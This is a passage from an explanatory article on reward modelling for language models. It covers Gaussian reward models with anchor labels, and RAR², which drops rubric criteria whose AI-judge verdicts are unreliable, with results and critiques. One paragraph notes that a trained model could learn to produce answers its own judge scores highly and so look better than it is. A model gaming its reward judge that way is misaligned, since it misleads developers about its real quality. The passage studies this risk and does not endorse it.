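Clean labels also take ratings to produce. In the budget of 8,000 ratings, 5% of the items is 400, and collecting eight ratings for each would use 3,200 ratings, or 40% of the budget. The averages would still have a reliability of only 0.84. Expert checks might use less of the budget, but any bias the experts share would pass into the corrected labels.

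### Predicting a mean and a spread

If people disagree about an answer for good reasons, a developer may want the reward model to learn how much they disagree. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split opinion only by giving two answers similar scores, so it can't distinguish a pair of equally bland answers from a pair on which people have strong but opposing preferences.

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean r and a spread s, and predicts

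P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices alone can't determine both quantities. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, people choose A 76% of the time. Doubling every mean and every spread gives the same 76%.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer solve this. One label records whether the answer clears a low bar, and the other records whether it clears a high bar. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 2, and 84% of judgments place an answer above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

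They trained models on four datasets with several judgments per pair. After training on the MultiPref dataset, Bradley–Terry reached 72% accuracy on RewardBench, the Gaussian model without bars reached 73%, and the versions with bars reached 78% to 82%. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one version with bars scored 58.2% after the same training, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

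The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from people. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's labels, and a fairer comparison would give the Bradley–Terry model the same labels. The learned spread may also partly reflect how hard the AI labels are to predict rather than how much people disagree. The spread still seems useful for avoiding overoptimization. When Fang and colleagues chose the best of several answers, subtracting a penalty for spread led to choices that a separate, larger reward model scored higher.

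### Dropping unreliable criteria

Some developers now replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. But AI judges, too, can score the same answer differently each time. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same 100 answers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave identical totals every time for 76 answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40.

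RAR² uses the Spearman–Brown formula to find criteria whose verdicts are mostly noise. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the judge applies every criterion to every answer five times. Take two criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, for eight of the answers | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of passing, for the other eight | 10% | 40% |
| Reliability of one verdict | 0.64 | 0.04 |
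| Reliability of the average of five | 0.90 | 0.17 |

With one verdict per answer, both criteria pass about half of the answers and look equally informative. Repeating the verdicts reveals the difference. The reliability of one verdict is the variance in the answers' chances of passing divided by the total variance of a verdict, which is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 for the first criterion and 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 for the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five verdicts has a reliability of 5 × 0.64 / (1 + 4 × 0.64) = 0.90 for the first criterion and 5 × 0.04 / (1 + 4 × 0.04) = 0.17 for the second.

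The method keeps a criterion if there is an estimated chance of at least 55% that the average of five verdicts has a reliability of 0.5 or more, which requires a single-verdict reliability of at least 1/6. The rule uses a probability because an estimate from only 16 answers is uncertain. Criteria that pass keep their original weights, however reliable they are.

RAR² outperformed a method that also averaged five verdicts but kept every criterion. The average score on five test sets rose from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Removing criteria at random lowered scores, so it mattered which criteria were removed. Averaging seven verdicts was no better than averaging five, which is consistent with the formula's diminishing returns.

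The gain depended heavily on the cutoff. It almost disappeared when the cutoff was 40% instead of 55%, and at 70% the model did worse than with no filter. The same AI judge supplied the training rewards and the main test scores, so a model that learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would look better than it was. The strongest evidence comes from a blind comparison of 200 pairs of answers, in which experts preferred RAR² in 151 pairs and the unfiltered method in 27.

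Yin and colleagues also report that, for their main judge, the training signal's agreement with experts on finance and law tasks rose from 72% to 96%. Filtering alone can't explain this, because it dropped only 15% of the cases, while the share of cases with wrong verdicts fell from 28% to under 2%. Either the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must have differed between the two comparisons.

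A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Making the judge always give its single most likely response made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%. If a judge always passes longer answers, it will give the same verdict all five times and the filter will keep the criterion. Adding other AI judges would expose only the biases they don't share, and the six models in *TaP* agreed with one another far more than people did.

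Filtering by reliability can remove the criteria that matter most. Applying the 0.5 cutoff to the psychiatrists' average ratings would keep relevance, actionability and active listening, but remove correctness, empathy, boundaries and both measures of harm. RAR² always keeps the criteria with the largest weights, so it avoids this problem only if whoever wrote the rubric gave safety a large weight.
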